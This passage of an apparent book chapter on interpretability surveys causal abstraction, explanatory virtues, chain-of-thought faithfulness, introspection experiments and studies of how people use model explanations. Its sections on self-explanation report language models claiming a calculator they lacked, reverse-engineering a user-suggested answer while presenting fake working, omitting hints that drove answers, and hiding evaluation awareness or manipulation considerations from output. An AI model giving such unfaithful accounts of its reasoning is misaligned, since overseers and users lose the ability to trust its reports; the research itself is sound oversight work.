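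Causal abstraction does not help rank approximate explanations of a network. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), an algorithm either is or is not an abstraction of a network, so the theory does not allow for explanations that are partly right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what someone wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. On this view, one mechanism can have many correct descriptions, as a city can have both a street map and a rail map. But differences in purpose don't account for the results from the tiny network. Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying, and many of these still differed on which algorithm the network used or where in the network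 it was.

The argument for uniqueness is also weaker than the argument for structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's no-miracles argument is that a network's success would be a miracle if the network had captured nothing real, and they list uniqueness among its conclusions. But the success would not be a miracle if the network had two good mechanisms, or one mechanism with two equally good descriptions.

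### Choosing between readings

If several readings fit, researchers need other grounds for choosing between them, and this problem has already come up in practice. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on clock arithmetic to group operations, a broad family that also includes combining one shuffle of a pack of cards with another. Stander and colleagues later analysed the same task. The two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for one model, though both explanations seemed valid.

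Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to introduce their list of explanatory virtues, properties they consider signs that an explanation is true. They regard simplicity, being hard to vary and fruitfulness as the most important for choosing between explanations.

Simplicity has at least three measures, which can rank explanations differently. Suppose someone claims that the network of Nanda and colleagues looks up each sum in a table. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, so one table is more parsimonious than five waves. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, and the table would need about 87,000, far more than the formula. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce the explanation. The table is simple by this measure, because a very short program can produce it by adding each pair of numbers and taking the remainder.

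For being hard to vary, which they take from Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity. The explanation with five waves seems to do well here. Dropping a wave would make its predictions much worse, and adding the sixth prominent frequency would make it longer for little gain, since the network's later steps hardly use that frequency. But the formula only compares an explanation with its near neighbours. A landscape can have many hilltops, and two very different explanations could both be hard to vary.

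Virtues can also pull in different directions. In the clinic network with two copies of each unit, the simplest perfect circuits have one copy of each. There are four of these, all equally simple, and all of them leave out half of the mechanism. Another virtue on the list, co-explanation, favours the fuller account. It is

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))],

which measures how much better E predicts the observations together than one by one. If all sixteen kinds of patient are equally common, a fever-and-rash unit switches on for a quarter of them. An explanation that treats two such units as copies expects both to be on for a quarter of patients, where independent units would both be on for only a sixteenth. Seeing both on therefore earns it log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The hard-to-vary formula counts these bits in log P(data | E) and sets them against the fuller account's extra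 complexity, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open which measure of complexity to use there.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. In their experiments it could not single out one, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit.

When two readings predict different results, researchers can usually run the experiment, which is better than weighing the readings' virtues. If someone claims that the clinic's network has only one fever-and-rash unit, researchers can switch that unit off for a child with only those two signs. The network will still refer the child, so the claim is false. A reading that predicts such results correctly is fruitful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because it succeeds on data that nobody had when it was proposed. Fruitfulness favours the Pizza over the Clock for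 some networks and the Clock for others.

Different readings of a network may predict the same result for every experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone could use any of these readings to predict or control the network, but no experiment could show which is its one true explanation.

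## Whether a language model's account of its own reasoning explains its output

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When asked why young children should not have tetracycline, it can write that the drug binds to calcium in their growing teeth and stains them. This answer contains an explanation, just as a textbook page does, because it states the reason that MYCIN's rule left out. Whether language models can also explain how they reach their answers is a separate question. Researchers have tested this by changing models' inputs or internal states and comparing the effects with what the models write about themselves.

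### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a small language model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at how it adds 36 and 59. They found two routes running side by side:

1. One route estimates the size of the sum. It adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets something near 92.
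2. The other route works out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

To find these routes, the researchers trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the model. Many of the features respond to something a person can name. The researchers plotted features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On these plots, a feature for "6 plus 9 in the last place" shows up as evenly spaced dots. They then traced which features had influenced the answer, and through which other features.

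The imitation could be wrong about the original model, so the researchers also changed the original. The 6-plus-9 feature was active when the model read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of that volume, the model has to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

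They also asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply was the schoolbook method: add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation too and found the same features active, so the new wording had not made it switch to that method. The reply is partly right, since the last-digit route does use 6 + 9, but the other route estimates the total without carrying anything.

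Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training favoured whatever internal steps produced correct sums, while the model's explanations imitate ones that people wrote. On this reading, the model had no insight into its own method and so was not hiding it.

One sum in one model cannot show that language models never have such insight. The researchers also say that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

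### Explaining the sum and explaining the model

The model's reply about carrying the 1 is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can follow it and check each step. But it does not explain how the model got 95. MYCIN had the opposite problem, since it could report which rule it was using but not the medical reason for the rule.

Suppose the clinic uses a language model that reads doctors' notes. It refers the girl with a stiff neck and drowsiness, and writes that these signs can mean a potentially fatal infection around the brain. Her doctor agrees. But the notes also contain a nurse's remark, "I'd admit this one", and the model would have followed that remark whatever the girl's signs were. The statement about infection is true and explains to her parents why she needs a hospital, but it doesn't explain why the model referred her.

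A model may well represent the subject matter of such an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Texas became active before it answered, and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had used the fact that Dallas is in Texas as a step towards its answer, although the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin. A model could use facts like this to explain why a rule holds, though it wouldn't need them just to follow the rule.

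People can check a model's explanation of a subject without examining the model. For example, a chemist can test whether tetracycline binds to calcium without knowing how the model came to write that it does. But to check a model's account of its own processing, people have to experiment on the model.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer. Many models instead write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so written reasoning can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

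A language model's account of its own reasoning does not always explain its output. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and worked out the square root of 64, consistent with its written reasoning. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers could not rule out that their method had missed some steps.

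In the third example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5, and wrote down the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. Someone reading its reasoning would wrongly think that it had reached 4 by calculating the cosine first. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the reasoning consistently ended at those instead. Suggesting a different answer to the square-root problem did not change the result.

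Researchers can run a similar test without looking inside a model. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "Hint: B". If the model switches to B only when the hint is there, the hint caused the switch, and an honest account of the answer should mention it. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' written explanations can systematically omit what determined their answers. Chen and colleagues used hints to test written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), they found models that failed to mention hints critical to their answers.

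Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often three reasoning models described the influence of such cues on their answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. When a cue had influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model from the same developer. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that reward models, which score responses during training, make written reasoning less faithful. That would make sense if responses that mention following a hint score lower than those that read like an expert's working.

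The improvement is large, but 41% of DeepSeek-R1's influenced answers still came with reasoning that left out the influence. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers gave the same model 445 logic puzzles, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of the helpful hints may have pointed to answers that the model would have reached anyway, and leaving those out would do little harm. Even so, a reader could not assume that there were no hints just because the reasoning mentioned none.

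Models also write unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is false, and a bias towards "yes" would explain both answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models did better on these questions too, but not perfectly.

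### Asking a model about a planted thought

In the hint tests, a model can fail to mention something in its input. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether Claude models can report something that researchers put directly into their internal activity. He calls a report introspective if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, so a report does not count if the model worked out its state by reading its own earlier words. The model must also have registered the state as its own before describing it, a condition for which Lindsey has only indirect evidence.

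The main experiment works like this:

1. Record the model's activity just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, add the difference to its activity, and ask whether it detects an injected thought.
3. Count a success only if the model answers yes, names the right concept, and answers yes before it writes the concept's name.

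At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The commercial models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether injections simply push a model towards "yes", Lindsey made the same injections while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not answer yes more often.

These controls make the successes hard to dismiss, but the model failed about four times out of five. After an injection of "ocean", the model in one reply denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections produced garbled text. The results also depend on how the question is worded. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected thought. When Lindsey left out such explanations and asked Opus 4.1 only whether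 it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it produced an output. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report depended on its internal state, so it met his second condition. The report was still a false explanation of the output, because Lindsey had written the word himself. A model can therefore read one of its own states correctly and still be wrong about what that state caused.

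*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on large open models and found that they detected injections more reliably than they identified them. The models could detect that something odd had happened without identifying it, and their wrong guesses included common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed less text to detect an injection than to name it correctly, and wrong names tended to come earlier than right ones.

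Some critics think that even this detection may fall short of introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input, which suggests a general response to anything unusual. It also cites evidence that injections can make models more likely to answer "yes", contrary to what Lindsey found in Opus 4.1. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this bias by offering ten position labels and "none" as possible answers, so a tendency to say "yes" does not help. It also argues that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of it into words. That seems fair, but a model may detect that something is wrong without knowing what, so detection falls well short of explanation.

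Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that when a model was asked plainly about an earlier injection, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, yet the model's middle layers showed signs of detection.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, developers could give them better examples to imitate. Li and colleagues used the hint test to create training data. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with hints, then removed each hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results and tested it on questions it had not seen. For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen.

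They did the same with changes to the model's internal activity. For instance, they copied some of the activity from when the model read "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. The table gives the share of predictions that were right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Model making the prediction about Qwen | Removing a hint | Changing internal activity |
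|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had chosen questions so that about half of the answers did change. Training helped a great deal, and it helped Qwen more than Llama. The researchers conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals, which gives it an advantage over other models in explaining itself.

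In another task, the researchers trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a much larger Llama model did worse on most measures. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. Even the successful copy of Qwen was not strictly explaining itself, because it was predicting the behaviour of the original, which the researchers had left unchanged.

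The trained copy's predictions about hints are still the kind of statement that Woodward's account requires, since they specify what would have happened if the input had been different. The girl's parents could use them to learn that the model would not have referred her without the nurse's remark. But the predictions do not describe the steps between input and output. A copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku could learn to predict every effect of changing a digit in 36 + 59 and still wrongly describe the method as carrying the 1.

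### What a model is in a position to report

Claude's answer about addition might be wrong because the steps it used were never in a form that it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a way to find out which of a model's internal states it can report. Let h be the model's activity at some layer and h′ its activity at the last layer, from which it chooses the next word. The researchers calculate

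J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

which measures how a small change at the earlier layer tends to affect the last one, now or later in the text. They average over 1,000 prompts so that J reflects a general readiness to use a word, not its role in one context. Applying J to the activity at a layer gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

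For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

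The same information can affect some answers through these patterns and others by a different route. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read each question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
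| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | yes | yes |

In another test, the model continued a text whose lines all had about the same length. To break the lines in the right places, it had to track how many characters it had written. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use information that is not yet in a form it can report, and asking about that information can put it in that form.

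To test whether these patterns matter more than others for reports, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full pattern for each concept in two. The part that the lens picks out accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. Asking the model about an injected thought gave another reason to be cautious about self-reports. When the researchers began the model's reply so that it only had to name the thought, it usually named the concept they had injected. When they had injected nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant".

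These results suggest that the mismatch in Claude's addition may arise because the model uses the rough estimate and the last digit as it uses the length of a line, without ever having them in a form it can report. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make this connection in a commentary that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They compare the mismatch with choice blindness in people. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the photograph that someone has chosen for another, and many people go on to explain why they chose the new one. Dehaene and Naccache add that the evidence for language models is not yet sufficient.

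The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the result of each operation, 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. In other tests, swaps worked least well for number words. Gurnee and colleagues think models may handle small numbers outside the reportable patterns, or the lens may look for numbers in the wrong form.

The lens also finds only concepts that have a single-token name, where a token is a word or part of one. It lists these concepts without showing how they are related. The list could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing whether the model connects them, which is the problem Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans". An explanation depends on such connections, so the lens can show which concepts a model has available for an explanation, but not whether the model has combined them into one.

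The method has some independent support. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lens favours patterns whose effects grow and stay consistent as they spread through a network. This theory explains earlier results without assuming that models have anything like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens works best in a certain range of layers.

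### How far to rely on written reasoning

Most of the failure rates above come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better or worse. Developers' research from 2026 still gives reasons for caution. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found signs that Anthropic's models were considering how to manipulate someone, or had recognised that they were being tested, when their output did not mention it. They do not think reading these hidden concepts would catch every problem, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass them.

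Written reasoning deserves more trust when a model could not have reached the answer without it. Opus 4.5 can solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, so any working it wrote out for that problem might have played no part in the answer. A model is much less likely to be able to complete a proof of several pages that way. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same when someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably did not get it from those steps. If the answer changes, the steps affected it, though something the model left out may have affected it too.

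The girl's doctor can use the written reasoning as a suggestion about what to test. If the model cites a stiff neck and drowsiness, she can remove each sign from the notes and run the model again. She should also remove the nurse's remark, but she would have to think of that herself because the model's explanation did not mention it.

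## Whether people can understand and use what is recovered

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the clinic's model might not help the girl's doctor. She might be unable to follow it, think she understands it when she doesn't, or understand it and still accept a wrong referral. Researchers need a different test for each failure. They can ask people whether an explanation makes sense to them, ask them to predict the model's next answer, or watch what they do when the model makes a mistake.

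### Pricing apartments with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. One version of the model used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used eight features, with the same weights for those two. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment in the test, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

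The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. Suppose someone guessed that the model would predict $1.0 million, saw that it predicted $1.2 million, and estimated $1.1 million. Their guess was off by $200,000, which measures how well they could predict the model. Their own estimate differed from the model's by $100,000, which measures how closely they followed it.

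People who saw the two weights of the simple model predicted its output most accurately. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Few people can compute a weighted sum of eight features in their heads, even when they can see every weight.

Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's weights followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On average, both groups would have made smaller errors by copying the model. The first group reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

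The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. In both experiments, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, even though they could have worked out from the weights why it was too high.

Two further experiments suggest a cause. In one, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights were then no worse than the others at correcting the mistake. In the other, half of 800 people saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't get the message, but made no significant difference if they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers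 distracted people from the apartment itself. They had also suspected that people were clinging to their earlier guesses of the model's prediction. That can't be the whole cause, because the last experiment left out the guessing step and seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the model when they didn't get the message.

The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights and looking for a case where it would fail. The readable model helped them find its faults, but they were looking for faults and had time to do it. The same was true of Rudin's team, who found errors in New York's electricity data. Someone pricing one apartment after another, or a nurse with a full waiting room, has a different task and less time.

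These experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not professionals. Judges who used Rudin's three rules every day might notice a bad prediction more easily. But we can't assume they would, since it also seemed obvious that people who saw the weights would notice the extra bathrooms.

### What people like in an explanation of a tree

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, asked people to rate explanations written in ordinary sentences. One tree decided whether a nursery should give a child priority, put them on a waiting list or reject them. The basic explanation gave the child's path through the tree. A longer explanation also addressed what a reader might have expected. For a child who already had good childcare, it stated that such children usually end up on the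 waiting list (54%, against 11% who get priority), but that those of average health whose parents have challenging jobs are almost certain to get priority.

The 41 people who judged the nursery explanations rated the longer ones 3.61 out of 5 for helping them understand the system's reasoning, and the shorter ones 3.02. The gap was widest when the tree's answer had surprised them, at 3.61 compared with 2.66. This fits Lipton's point about contrast, because a surprised reader wants to know why the child got priority rather than a place on the waiting list. Another 42 people judged explanations of a tree that predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. They preferred the longer explanations overall, but their ratings for understanding were too close to show a difference.

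The longer explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, so some people may just have liked getting more detail. Length cannot be the only reason, though, because one type of longer explanation did no better than the basic one in either group.

In a second study, 89 people imagined being patients whose risk of heart disease a decision tree had predicted. Maruf and colleagues gave them a goal of understanding, changing or keeping the prediction, and let them choose follow-up questions. "Which factor changes will result in a specific different prediction for me?" ranked first or second for all three goals. For one 57-year-old man at high risk, the answer was that the prediction would change if his total cholesterol came down from high or his HDL ("good") cholesterol improved from borderline to optimal.

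The same man could ask what would happen if he started smoking. The system would reply that his prediction would stay the same, because smoking has no effect on it given his age, sex and cholesterol. This explains the tree correctly, but it is terrible advice about his heart. Even if the reply were clear, a reader who took it as a fact about the world would understand less than before.

Both studies used ratings to measure what people thought of the explanations. Participants also guessed the tree's answer for each case, but they guessed before seeing the explanation for that case, and neither study reported whether the explanations made later guesses more accurate. The ratings therefore show that people felt they understood the tree, but not whether they did.

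### Doctors and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help professionals reject bad predictions. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the models were biased on purpose. One, for example, was too ready to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays as explanations. Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and the models changed it like this:

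| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model's predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard model's predictions and heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model's predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased model's predictions and heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, a difference small enough to be chance. Heat maps are badly suited to showing that a model relies on age, because they mark locations on an X-ray and age is not a location. A clinician would have to notice that the map highlighted something irrelevant, and then guess that the model was responding to age. A sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia for most patients over 80" might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

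*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this. An average over so many tasks could hide some explanations that work well, but the result still counts against assuming that people given an explanation will know when to overrule the model.

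### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The explanations in all these experiments used concepts that people already had, such as bathrooms, childcare and pneumonia. A network may also use a pattern that nobody has a concept for. In a pilot for the apartment study, participants who had seen the simple model's weights began to make estimates close to its predictions before they saw those predictions, which is slight evidence that people can absorb a model's rule. But a rule that uses a familiar feature like the number of bathrooms is easy to learn. A harder test is whether experts can learn something from a model that performs better than they do.

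AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from it and teach them to grandmasters. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activity, that is, a list of numbers v that gives a position with activity z the score v · z. They look for one like this:

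1. Find a position where AlphaZero considered two lines of play and clearly preferred one.
2. Record the network's activity along the preferred line (z⁺) and along the rejected line (z⁻).
3. Use an optimisation procedure to find a v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that v · z⁺ is greater than v · z⁻ all along the two lines.

If the activity were (2, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (0, 1, 5) on the rejected line, v could be (1, 0, 0), which gives the lines scores of 2 and 0. Real activity has far more numbers, and many directions will separate two lines without meaning anything. The journal version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack.

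They therefore filtered the candidates, first for teachability and then for novelty. To test teachability, they took positions that scored highly for a concept and trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero to choose the strong version's moves in them. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on other positions that scored highly for it. To test for novelty, they kept a concept if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on human games.

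Four leading grandmasters then took a test in three phases. First they tried to solve positions that exemplified the concepts, without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. Finally they tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the last phase than in the first.

Four players are too few to support a strong conclusion. If the training had no effect, and each player was equally likely to do better or worse in the last phase, all four would do better one time in sixteen. The experiment also had no control group, so the players may have improved because they had warmed up or because the later positions were easier. Some may have learned the kinds of moves AlphaZero generally plays instead of a particular concept. A larger study could separate these possibilities by having some players study AlphaZero's moves in positions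 unrelated to the concepts, then giving everyone the same final test.

The result is more interesting than its size alone would indicate because the players were grandmasters. They have studied chess since childhood and already know most of what books could teach them, so they had little room for easy gains. This is some evidence that AlphaZero's network held patterns that top players did not fully know and could begin to learn from examples.

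It is weaker evidence that the network held explanations. The grandmasters saw positions and moves, but no reasons for the moves. A strong player can often work out a reason, for instance that a quiet move prevents a defence ten moves later, but then the player has supplied the explanation, as Bohr did for Balmer's formula. A player could also learn to make the right kind of move without being able to say why, like the doctors who wrote MYCIN's rules.

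### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of concepts that a machine uses but people don't have. People lack the first kind only because nobody has encountered them yet, and could learn them with effort or a good translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second kind alien concepts. These affect what the machine does, but people cannot understand them. If the important concepts in a network are alien, researchers could locate its mechanism exactly and still not understand it.

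According to their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, this does not happen. In its strong form, the principle holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge, provided the intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour. The idea comes from Deutsch and resembles the claim that any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. Similarly, on this view, a person with notebooks, software and good explanations could understand any mind in the same class.

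Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and give no arguments that it is true. They leave others to define the complexity class and specify how to measure "most". They argue that the conjecture matters because mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if even the weak form were false. They also think that if it is true, anything machines discover could become human knowledge.

The AlphaZero experiment gives the conjecture limited support. The grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn some concepts outside C_H, but Schut and colleagues had already discarded every concept that another network could not learn from examples. The discarded concepts may have been meaningless directions or alien concepts, and the grandmasters' success with the rest is little evidence of how many there were of each.

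Testing the conjecture also requires a more precise definition of "understand". A network might refer patients using a pattern with 50,000 conditions and no shorter description. With enough time and paper, a person could check every condition and predict every answer. They would score perfectly on the test Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used for predicting a model, yet they might have no more idea of what the conditions had in common than when they started. If checking counts as understanding, the conjecture seems true but uninteresting, since anyone can check a full trace of a network in the same way. If understanding requires an account short enough to keep in mind, the truth of the conjecture depends on whether such accounts exist.

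Measuring "most" is also difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one possible measure, the share of variation in a network's behaviour that people can account for. By that measure, a hospital could understand 99% of a network's behaviour and still miss the concept behind its rare fatal errors.

### New words for a machine's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the same gap between human and machine concepts in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They propose to fill it with new words that people and models share. Some would name human concepts that people want to teach machines, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word must be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to carry information.

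Researchers have added new words to a language model by giving each word an entry in the model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that entry, until the model responds to the word as intended. One of these words controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes its answers more varied.

These demonstrations show that a new word can be a good way to control a model, but length and variety are ideas that people already had. Teaching people a new concept from the model is harder. Suppose researchers found that the clinic's language model responded to a pattern in doctors' notes that English has no word for, and called it "dreff". Doctors could learn to type "ignore dreff" and get better referrals without knowing what dreff was. MYCIN's phrase "compromised host" was a similar label, although it did connect with things doctors knew.

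To learn what "dreff" means, doctors would need examples of notes with and without it, much as the grandmasters needed positions. Researchers could then show them new notes and ask whether the model would detect dreff in them. Doctors who usually answered correctly would have learned the concept, at least well enough to recognise it. They still might not know whether dreff was associated with needing hospital care, or why.

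Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which machine concepts people could ever understand, while Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want a way to talk about them. A shared word would help with any concept that is merely unfamiliar, but if a concept were truly alien, people could use the word without being able to learn what it means.

### From the model to the world

Mastering dreff would not teach a doctor anything about disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing scientists want to understand. She thinks the model's complexity matters much less.

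Two of Sullivan's examples are networks that classify photographs. One distinguishes skin cancers from harmless marks. Dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a mark's appearance is related to whether it is cancer, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its steps. The other is meant to predict people's sexual orientation from their faces. Little evidence connects facial features to sexual orientation, and the network could have been using grooming or the style of the photographs, so its accuracy does not help anyone understand sexual orientation. Since the networks are equally hard to read, she thinks the evidence must explain why only one of them can add to understanding.

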